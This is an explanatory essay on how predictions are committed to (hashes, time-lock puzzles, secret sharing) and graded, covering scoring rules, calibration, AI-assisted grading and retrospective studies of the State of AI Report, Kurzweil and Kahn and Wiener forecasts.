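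A hash proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the author wrote only one. Suppose a pundit wants to appear to have predicted whether the government will lose an election, whether the central bank will raise interest rates, and whether two airlines will merge. There are eight possible combinations of outcomes. The pundit writes a prediction for each and publishes all eight hashes, perhaps on different websites. After the events, the pundit reveals only the correct text. It matches its hash, so the pundit seems to have predicted all three events correctly. With ten events, the trick takes 1,024 hashes, which a computer can produce instantly.

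The random strings even help the pundit cheat, because they hide the fact that the eight texts are nearly identical. Readers should therefore credit a hash only if its author announced in advance a single numbered list of all their hashes and promised to reveal every text by a certain date. Any text that stays hidden counts as a miss. Under this rule the pundit has to reveal all eight predictions. They contain 24 answers, of which 12 are right, the same as the average from tossing a coin. The rule still works only if the pundit uses one name, so a register that checks identities is safer.

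Hash functions can also become unsafe as researchers find weaknesses in them. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger pretended to have predicted the winner of the 2008 American presidential election with a PlayStation 3, to show that people should stop using an older function, MD5. They published an MD5 hash and said they were keeping the name secret to avoid influencing voters, but they had prepared a dozen documents with different winners, all with that same hash. For a prediction that has to last for decades, the author should publish hashes from two unrelated functions. The custodian can add a hash from a newer function if one of the old ones looks weak.

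### Time-lock puzzles

With a hash, readers depend on the author to reveal the text. A time-lock puzzle avoids this by encrypting the text so that anyone can decrypt it, but only after a very long calculation. The cryptographer Ron Rivest set the best-known example, LCS35, in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and meant it to take 35 years to solve.

The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a certain 616-digit number and keeps only the remainder. Doing the same to each new remainder, 79,685,186,856,218 times in all, gives the number that unlocks the message. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers sharing the steps would be no faster than one.

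Rivest didn't have to do this himself, because he knew the two prime numbers whose product is the 616-digit number. The shortcut is easy to see with small primes, such as 7 and 11, whose product is 77. Squaring ten times gives 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can subtract 1 from each and multiply the results, which gives 6 × 10 = 60. Ten squarings of 2 make 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The answer is therefore 2⁴, or 16, and it takes only a moment to find. (With numbers this small, a solver would also notice that the results repeat. With Rivest's number they take far too long to repeat for this to help.)

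In April 2019 Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved Rivest's puzzle after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A separate team using specially designed hardware was about to finish after roughly two months. Rivest had tried to allow for faster computers, but the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35, and neither Fabrot nor the team was working on it for most of that time. A time-lock therefore guarantees that a certain amount of calculation is needed to open it, but it sets the opening date only very roughly.

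The main advantage of a time-lock puzzle for predictions is that the author can't hide an embarrassing text. If the pundit had put the eight predictions into time-lock puzzles, anyone willing to run a computer for long enough could have opened all eight. But few people would do that for years to read a stranger's forecast. It is usually more practical to encrypt the text and divide the key among trustees, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, the key can be divided among five trustees so that any three can rebuild it but two learn nothing about it. If each trustee has an independent 80% chance of still having their part when the date arrives, there is a 94% chance that at least three parts survive.

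### Whether to seal or publish

Publishing a prediction lets people criticize it early, which makes open registers useful, and encourages them to make copies of the record. But it can also influence the predicted event. If a well-known economist predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Other forecasters may also copy a published number, which makes their agreement less informative.

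An author can often get most of the benefits of both by publishing the question and resolution criteria in full but only a hash of the probability, then revealing the probability after the deadline. This lets critics improve the question without seeing the probability. The random string is essential because without it a reader could find a whole-number percentage in at most 101 guesses. In the bank example, the question alone might alarm customers, so the economist would do better to hide everything and ask one discreet colleague to check the wording.

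The longer the forecast, the stronger the case for publishing it rather than sealing it. Over a few months, the author is unlikely to lose the text, and publishing it could easily affect the result. Over fifty or a hundred years, one person's prediction will rarely affect the outcome much, but there are many chances for a sealed copy to be lost. Watkins's predictions from 1900 survived because a popular magazine printed many copies of them. Letters that Detroit residents wrote in the same month also survived, but their survival depended on a single box for a hundred years.

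## Grading and scoring when the date arrives

When a prediction falls due, somebody has to decide whether it came true. A lenient judge can turn a poor record into a good one, however carefully the predictor worded the prediction. The following procedure makes that harder:

1. Freeze the wording. Copy the prediction and its resolution criteria exactly. If it contains several claims, separate them before looking at the outcomes.
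2. Gather the evidence in one file for all the judges, starting with the source that the criteria name. Save copies of any web pages.
3. Find at least three judges and remove the predictor's name. Give each judge the predictions in a different random order, and have them work alone.
4. Ask each judge for a verdict and a sentence or two explaining it.
5. Publish every verdict, including the minority ones, and report how often the judges agreed.
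6. Accept appeals for a fixed period, and let someone who was not a judge decide them. If a verdict changes, keep the old one visible.

Judges will recognise some famous predictions even without the name, but removing it costs nothing. Four verdicts are enough:

- Hit: events met every condition by the deadline.
- Partial: the main event happened by the deadline, but a specific condition failed, such as its size or who brought it about.
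- Miss: the deadline passed and the main event had not happened.
- Cannot be judged: reasonable readings of the wording lead to different verdicts, or the evidence doesn't exist.

Without a separate verdict for predictions too vague to judge, judges tend to mark them "partial", which rewards vagueness. A prediction should stay open until its deadline passes.

The percentage of verdicts on which two judges agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Suppose each calls 90% of the predictions misses and the rest hits. Even if they chose at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

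kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these judges agree on 85% of the predictions, kappa is only 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report is an annual survey of the field by Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Its editor, Nathan Benaich, and his team end each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grade them a year later. Through the 2026 edition, they had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

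The team's rules are good. Each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, so that people can check it within about a year. The team promises never to edit the wording after publication or quietly revise a verdict, and it prints a one-line reason for each grade. It grades a prediction as "partial" if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the trend may have appeared at a different company, or a figure may have approached the threshold without crossing it.

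In July 2026 the team broke down the 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions by topic:

| Topic | Hits | Partials | Misses | Rate with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Biology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Safety | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Media | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
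| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

(The table omits two topics that have one prediction each.) The team concludes that it is better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. The policy results don't fit this conclusion well. Geopolitics and investment have only four predictions each, so changing one verdict could move either figure by 25 points.

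The team thinks its misses were mostly wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model also came too early. The explanation fits these two cases, but it is hard to refute because almost any missed prediction might still come true later. The team could test it by rechecking all 23 misses five years after their deadlines.

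In 2024 the State of AI Report team predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to make products that customers wanted. Instead it rose from $1.4 billion that year to about $3 billion in 2025. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the team had not separated whether the robots would work commercially from whether investors would keep funding the attempt. Next time it can make a separate prediction about each.

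### The trouble with grading oneself

Because the team publishes its reasons, readers can check its verdicts. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists all 69, and several don't follow the team's own rules:

- In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model it cites reached 89.53% with about a fifth of them. The team called this a hit, but by its own definition it is a partial at best.
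- In 2023 it predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. It called this a hit because one song "already did this" and another reached number 27 in Germany.
- Also in 2023, it predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. A prediction-market page, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, preserves the word "acquires". The next edition changed this to "acquires or builds", and the team called it a hit because large companies were designing their own chips. It discloses the change, but on the original wording this looks like a miss.
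- In 2018 it predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate without major alternatives. The verdict is a partial, with the remark that it is "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". A better verdict would be "cannot be judged".
- In 2025 it predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 midterm or governors' elections. The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report came out on 8 October, before the vote. According to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, the team chose "partial" because the effect on the results was still unknown. It should have left the prediction open.

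At least one verdict seems too harsh. The team expected Apple's research to speed up the move to AI that runs on personal devices. It says it was right about the trend but wrong about who would drive it. That matches its definition of a partial, but it recorded a miss.

Regrading these six predictions brings the totals to 30 hits, 13 partials and 24 misses, with two predictions left out. The strict hit rate falls from 48% to 45%, and the rate with half credit for partials falls from 57% to 54%. These changes are small, though a full review might find more. Partials also increased in 2025, to five of the ten predictions, while no earlier year had more than two.

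Benaich has acknowledged unspecified conflicts of interest, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 edition. Nothing suggests that these affected the verdicts, but readers wouldn't have to wonder whether they did if an outside panel graded the predictions.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Self-grading made a much bigger difference for Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counts 147 predictions for that year and rates 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Nine months earlier he had counted 108 predictions in the book and rated 102 correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

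Stuart Armstrong organised an outside assessment of Kurzweil's predictions, which he split into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered and nine returned assessments, giving 531 verdicts on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* (2013), each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all skip the same ones. Volunteers were told not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements or mark statements down for being trivial, and to consider whether someone who believed a statement in 1999 could have profited from it.

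A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded 171 of the same statements, and its members could choose which ones to do. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports both sets of results:

| Graders | What they graded | Correct or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% |
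| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements | 30% |

Armstrong's volunteers judged 46% of the statements false or weakly false and could not decide on the rest. Luu got 7%, but he graded a different list, taken from Wikipedia.

Much of the gap comes from different readings of ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he rates this correct because he counts music players, cameras and phones as computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He rates this "essentially correct" by imagining someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a headset and a printer, and noting that multicore processors would soon push the number past twelve.

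John Rennie's article in IEEE Spectrum suggests a good test for generous readings of a prediction. If a reading would have made the prediction true on the day it was made, the reading is too generous. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. Rennie points out that if smartphones are enough to make this true, it was already true in 2005, when many people in the audience may have had one in their pockets.

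Kurzweil's other main defence is that a prediction can be useful even if it comes true slightly late. He writes that his critics usually think he is wrong by decades or centuries. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he will lose his bet with Kapor but will have been closer to the truth than they were. This is a reasonable argument for recording how late each prediction was, or for comparing predicted and actual pace, as the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* does. But lateness explains little of the gap here, because Armstrong told his volunteers to accept anything that had come true by 2011.

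Predictions that make several claims have to be split into separate statements before grading, because the number of statements also affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, which makes one correct statement out of two. A judge who graded both parts together might have recorded a single miss.

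The volunteers could also have been wrong about the facts, since few people know how common every new device is. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many verdicts changed. Giving them all the same evidence file at the start would have served the same purpose. Outside judges who work separately also often disagree. A panel of eight found that about 40% of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 innovations had come true in time, while the futurist Andy Hines put the figure at 49%.

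Judges may also tend to agree with whatever they read. To check for this, an organiser can give half of them the opposite statement. If 60% of one half accept that most portable computers lack keyboards, and 55% of the other half accept that most have them, the statement is too loose to judge.

### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

Even fair verdicts don't show how much foresight a predictor had. The economist Bryan Caplan has a 100% record in Luu's assessment, but mostly because he made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones.

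Benaich's team writes that most of its predictions concern unusual events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison, and anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. That is mostly fair, but several of its correct predictions were that little would change. In 2019, for example, it predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The highest figure it later cited was 1.45 million miles.

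Of the team's 69 predictions, 33 (48%) came fully true, so someone who answered "no" to all of them would have been right slightly more often, 36 times (52%). But the team chose which events to predict, while the person answering "no" only reacted to those choices. Whether the team showed skill therefore depends on how often similar events happen. Picking events that happen 48% of the time takes skill if similar events happen 20% of the time, but not if they happen half the time.

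Nobody knows the base rate for this set. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus resolve as "yes", but those questions may be easier or harder than the predictions here. A better baseline is how likely other people thought the same predictions were at the time. The market page on the chip acquisition, for instance, shows a 31% chance. Visitors to the State of AI Report's website can now vote on the open predictions, and their votes should provide a rough comparison in 2027.

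### Scoring probabilities

A hit rate treats a forecaster who gave an event 95% the same as one who gave it 55%. The Brier score takes account of the difference:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a forecaster makes five predictions:

| Probability (p) | Outcome (o) | (p − o)² |
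|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.64 ÷ 5 = 0.128. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster did much better than that, even though one bad forecast accounts for about three-quarters of the total.

Squaring the error gives people a reason to report the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse. Without the squaring, their expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they could expect a better score by exaggerating.

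The log score also rewards honesty:

log score = mean of −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

In the example, those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the score is 0.40. Lower is again better, and always saying 50% gives 0.69. The two scores differ most for forecasters who are nearly certain and wrong. If an event doesn't happen, changing the forecast from 99% to 99.99% raises its Brier score only from 0.98 to 1.00, but doubles its log score from 4.6 to 9.2. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong has an infinite log score, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however accurate later forecasts are.

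The log score therefore suits questions where the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand matters, such as the risk of a disaster. For an ordinary survey, the Brier score penalises a single mistake less heavily. Organisers who prefer the log score can limit answers to between 1% and 99%.

### Reading a calibration table

A single score doesn't tell forecasters what they are doing wrong. For that, they can group their forecasts by stated probability and count how many events happened in each group. Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts:

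| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

This forecaster seems overconfident, since events at both ends of the table were less predictable than the stated probabilities suggest. But luck could explain some of it. If the events in the 70% group really had a 70% chance each and were independent, there would be a 23% chance of 12 or fewer happening. The same calculation for the 90% group gives only a 4% chance of 15 or fewer, so that row is better evidence of overconfidence.

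The forecaster's Brier score is 0.214, and correcting the calibration would improve it by less than 0.01. The rest of the score depends mainly on how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, which Bosse and colleagues call refinement. Someone who said 47% for all 100 events would have been perfectly calibrated, because 47 of them happened. But they would have had a worse score, 0.249, and their forecasts wouldn't have shown which events were more likely to happen.

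Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score into these parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + base rate × (1 − base rate)

They tested several language models on 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, about 29% of which resolved "yes". The last term was therefore 0.207, which is also the score for always saying 29%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a calibration error of 0.013 and a refinement of 0.085, so its score was about 0.013 − 0.085 + 0.207 = 0.135 (the exact score was 0.134). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, which is 28% better than always saying 50% but only 13% better than always giving the base rate. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) compares its system's score of 0.186 with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, which may similarly make the system look better than a comparison with the base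 rate would.

Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some questions are harder than others. Even on the same questions, it takes many forecasts to tell which of two people is the better forecaster. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The first will score better by 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about nine times that. It would take about 340 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

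### Scoring ranges

People often predict quantities, such as a company's value in 2030, by giving a prediction interval. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers about 30 questions. Half asked for a probability, and half for a low and a high number that the respondent was 90% sure the answer would fall between. He offered to email people each January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their answers and show how they were doing.

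90% ranges can reveal overconfidence before any outcome is known. If two people's ranges for the same question do not overlap, at least one must be wrong. In a large group, enough of these conflicts can show that many people are too sure of their answers.

Suppose 100 people answer a question with ranges that they are 90% confident contain the answer. Forty of the ranges end below 50, 35 start above 80, and the other 25 cover every possible answer. At least 35 people will be wrong if the answer is below 50, at least 40 if it is above 80, and 75 if it is in between. So at least 35% will be wrong whatever happens, when only 10% should be. A single question might be an exception, since well-calibrated people are sometimes wrong together. But if this happens on most questions, the group is overconfident, although nobody can yet tell which members are.

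On the day a survey closes, an organiser can work out the smallest possible share of wrong answers to each question. The organiser finds the number that falls inside the most ranges, then calculates the share of ranges that exclude it.

Once the answers are known, the simplest measure is how many ranges contained them. Of fifteen 90% ranges, 13 or 14 should contain the answer. A well-calibrated person would still get 11 or fewer about 6% of the time, so one questionnaire can reveal only severe overconfidence in an individual.

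This measure is also easy to cheat. Someone can give nine ranges from zero to a trillion and one from 3 to 4, and will probably be right nine times out of ten without having said anything useful. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for errors. For a 90% range it is:

interval score = width + 20 × distance from the range to the answer

The score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance from the range to the answer, and lower scores are better. The distance is zero if the answer is inside the range. The 20 comes from dividing 2 by the 10% chance of being wrong. A range of 40 to 60 scores 20 if the answer is 55, but 220 if the answer is 70. A range of 0 to 100 scores 100 in both cases.

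The score is in the same units as the question, so when scores are averaged, a question in billions of dollars would outweigh one about percentages. For quantities that can grow many times over, the organiser can take logarithms of the range and the answer before scoring. Being wrong by a factor of two then adds the same penalty for a small company as for a large one.

### Language models as graders

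Grading takes a lot of time. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, an experienced forecaster with AI assistance needed an average of 13 minutes to settle each question carefully, and some questions took up to 55. At that rate, all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours, or eight working weeks. The researchers used language models with web access instead. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, and a different model, Opus 4.5, produced a separate answer for the 131 questions where the three copies' answers differed.

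To check the models' verdicts, the forecaster settled 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have had no verdict because the necessary data were unavailable. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The models were particularly bad at recognising that a question could not be judged. The Gemini copies would have given a verdict on all 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. They also struggled to establish that something had not happened. An absence of news stories is strong evidence that the United States did not attack Greenland, but it doesn't show whether the US Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, as one question asked.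 A grader has to search the Treasury's database to find that out, and most AI tools of the time had trouble with search forms and long PDF files.

Using several models helps less than it seems to, because they can make the same mistake. The two Gemini copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed copy on about 100. Verdicts are therefore more independent when the models have different instructions and, preferably, come from different companies. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but unanimous verdicts still need checking.

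A model's instructions affect what its grades can be used for. For *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had GPT-5.1 review 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He asked it to pick the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments and to give people letter grades. The review took about an hour and cost about $58. This is a cheap way to find interesting old comments, and he enjoyed reading the results. But he did not define the grades, the model could see the usernames, and he describes no comparison with human grades.

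The results can't be used to calculate a hit rate either, because the model chose which comments to grade in light of the outcomes. A better method uses two passes. In the first, a model lists every prediction in a discussion without judging any. In the second, another model grades each prediction separately, using written definitions and without seeing the commenter's name.

Soru and Marshall built a fact checker with three verdicts: "happened", "did not happen" and "inconclusive". Its verdicts matched their manual checks on all 150 forecasts. If those forecasts were a random sample of the ones it will grade, its true error rate could still be as high as 2%. It also found that a few of the events had already happened when the system forecast them. Human graders should check for this too, because such forecasts don't test foresight.

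Anyone who uses a model as a grader can check it like this:

1. Choose predictions at random from each of the model's verdicts, including the rare ones.
2. Have people grade them without seeing what the model decided.
3. Count each kind of error separately, since wrong hits and wrong misses can cancel out in the hit rate while still giving individual forecasters the wrong scores.
4. Use the error rates to correct the total.

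Suppose a model grades 1,000 predictions and calls 300 of them hits. People check 100 of those hits and confirm 70. They also check 100 of the other 700 predictions and find 5 that were hits. The best estimate is then 70% of 300 plus 5% of 700, or 245 hits, which is a hit rate of about 25% instead of 30%. At 13 minutes each, the 200 checks take 43 hours, compared with 217 for grading everything by hand. If the organiser later changes the model or its instructions, the old error rates no longer apply, and people have to check a sample of the new verdicts.

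## How long-range predictions of the twentieth century turned out

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. The book drew together five years of work on the future at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded. Several people have since graded its predictions, and each found that fewer than half came true.

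### Grading Kahn and Wiener

For Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each of the hundred innovations on this scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
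5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted an innovation as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and between 40% and 45% met that standard. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the figure at about 45%. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communication were right, but no more than half came true in any of the other eight fields. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 the technologies behind computers had been getting cheaper and more powerful for some time, so a forecaster could follow the trend.

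The scale mixes up whether something happened with how impressive the prediction was, which affects the count. If seven judges say "okay" and one says "not yet", the average is 2.125 and the innovation fails, although seven of the eight think it happened. An innovation passes with an average of exactly 2 if four judges say "bingo" and four say "not yet", even though half think it didn't happen.

The judges also disagreed greatly about how many innovations had occurred. They agreed most about items with a plain meaning, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, which a household either can or can't get. They agreed least about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Someone thinking of exercise videos would say these had arrived, while someone expecting a machine that teaches tennis would say they hadn't.

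Predictions that list many things cause a different problem. One of the four best-rated predictions was that lasers and masers (their microwave equivalents) would have many uses, including measuring, cutting, welding and power transmission. By 2000 lasers did most of these things, but sending power by laser was still experimental. A judge who insisted on every part would have called the prediction a miss. One of the four worst-rated was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, among other purposes. Taken literally, part of this was already true in 1967, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both dug craters with them. The judges presumably took it to mean that the practice would become normal.

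### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each innovation. They wrote that "a responsible opinion" could be found that each one was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that they expected 90–95 of the hundred to come true, they were badly overconfident. Someone who gave each innovation a 90% chance and saw 45% of them happen would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions tend to be right 70–80% of the time, according to Muehlhauser.

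Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, on which Kahn and Wiener meant only that 90–95 of the innovations each had a good chance, perhaps 65–90%. He rejects it because the book follows the hundred innovations with 25 "less likely" ones, which Kahn and Wiener call even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If all 25 were less likely than anything on the main list, each innovation on the main list must have had a chance above 83%.

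This argument seems right, though it relies on reading a loose remark as exact arithmetic. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list headed "very likely". Even read generously, they were too confident. It is harder to say whether their forecasts were better than anyone else's, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same hundred innovations were.

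### Three larger studies

Three studies have graded forecasts from many sources. One of them, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), came out of a project for the US Defense Department that examined 300 technology forecasts. Each forecast gave a year for an event, and the researchers counted it as a success if the event missed that year by no more than 30% of the time the forecast looked ahead. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead, 38–39% succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Of nine features of the forecasts, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

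Open Philanthropy then paid for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins, who had also worked on the earlier study, included only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. She used the same 30% rule, except where a forecast gave its own range of dates. The forecasts came from 16 documents dated 1964 to 2000, which Open Philanthropy chose partly for their rigour. They covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources, as well as technology. Her team extracted 769 forecasts, judged 761 specific enough to check, and established what had happened for 435. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded.

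For the other 326, the team ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every one of those had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. The true rate is probably nearer the middle of that range, but forecasts that are hard to check may well have succeeded at a different rate from the rest.

Kahn and Wiener's book was one of the 16 documents. Mullins's team checked 32 forecasts from it and counted 12 successes (37.5%).

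The third study had a much more favourable result. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Kott and Perconti then settled disagreements, giving more weight to the most knowledgeable graders and to clear published evidence. The average grade was 0.76.

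Several choices helped to make this figure high. A technology counted if anyone in any developed country had a tested system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and gave partial credit. The list contains pairs of nearly opposite predictions, and at least one prediction in such a pair will usually be right. For example, one source said that there would be no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected an aircraft with a laser that could destroy another aircraft. There is a similar pair about electromagnetic guns.

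Kott and Perconti made other choices that may have lowered the forecasters' scores. They graded the statements two years before the deadline, and they reworded cautious forecasts as firm ones, for example changing "It is possible, if research goes well" to "will be available by 2020".

Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since armies can keep paying for research on a weapon for decades without getting one. Kott was the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, so they had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

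### Why the results cannot be pooled

| Study | What it graded | Years ahead | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | Up to 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight experts | 40–45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Mostly under 20 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
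| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects | 10 or more | As above, or within a stated range | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with part credit | 0.76 on average |

The same forecast could pass in one study and fail in another, so combining these results into one hit rate for long-range forecasting would be misleading. Suppose someone predicted in 1970 that a certain machine would be in use in 1990, and it went on sale in 1983. Kott and Perconti would count a success because the machine existed by the deadline, and Albright's judges would probably agree. Mullins's rule required the event to fall between 1984 and 1996, so the forecast would fail as too pessimistic because the machine went on sale a year before that window. If "in use" meant use by most households, and that happened in 1998, the forecast would fail as too optimistic.

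The samples also overlap. *The Year 2000* supplied all of Albright's forecasts and some of Mullins's, so counting both samples would give Kahn and Wiener extra weight. Forecasts from one document also tend to share assumptions. A single report from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, supplied 76 of Mullins's 435 forecasts, and a quarter of those succeeded. If its writers misjudged economic growth, many of its forecasts would have failed together, so they are weaker evidence than 76 independent forecasts would be.

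Pooling would also average easy predictions with hard ones. One forecast in Mullins's set was that most of the world's population would still be Asian in 2000. Getting this right deserves much less credit than correctly forecasting home satellite television.

### Whether the forecasts beat guessing

Mullins reports that every method of forecasting did better than an uninformed guess, but the evidence supports this only for most of the methods, and not for expert opinion. Her team estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that the forecast could be for any year up to 36 years ahead and the event could happen at any time in 59 years. They then tested whether each method's success rate was significantly *below* 21%. None was, but that doesn't show that they were all above it.

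Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, slightly less often than random guesses of the date. Trend analysis, computer models and scenarios clearly did better than random guesses, with success rates from 31% to 49% (these figures leave out 12 forecasts that were wrong by more than 23 years). But random guesses are easy to beat, and someone who assumed that populations would keep growing at the current rate would probably have beaten them too.

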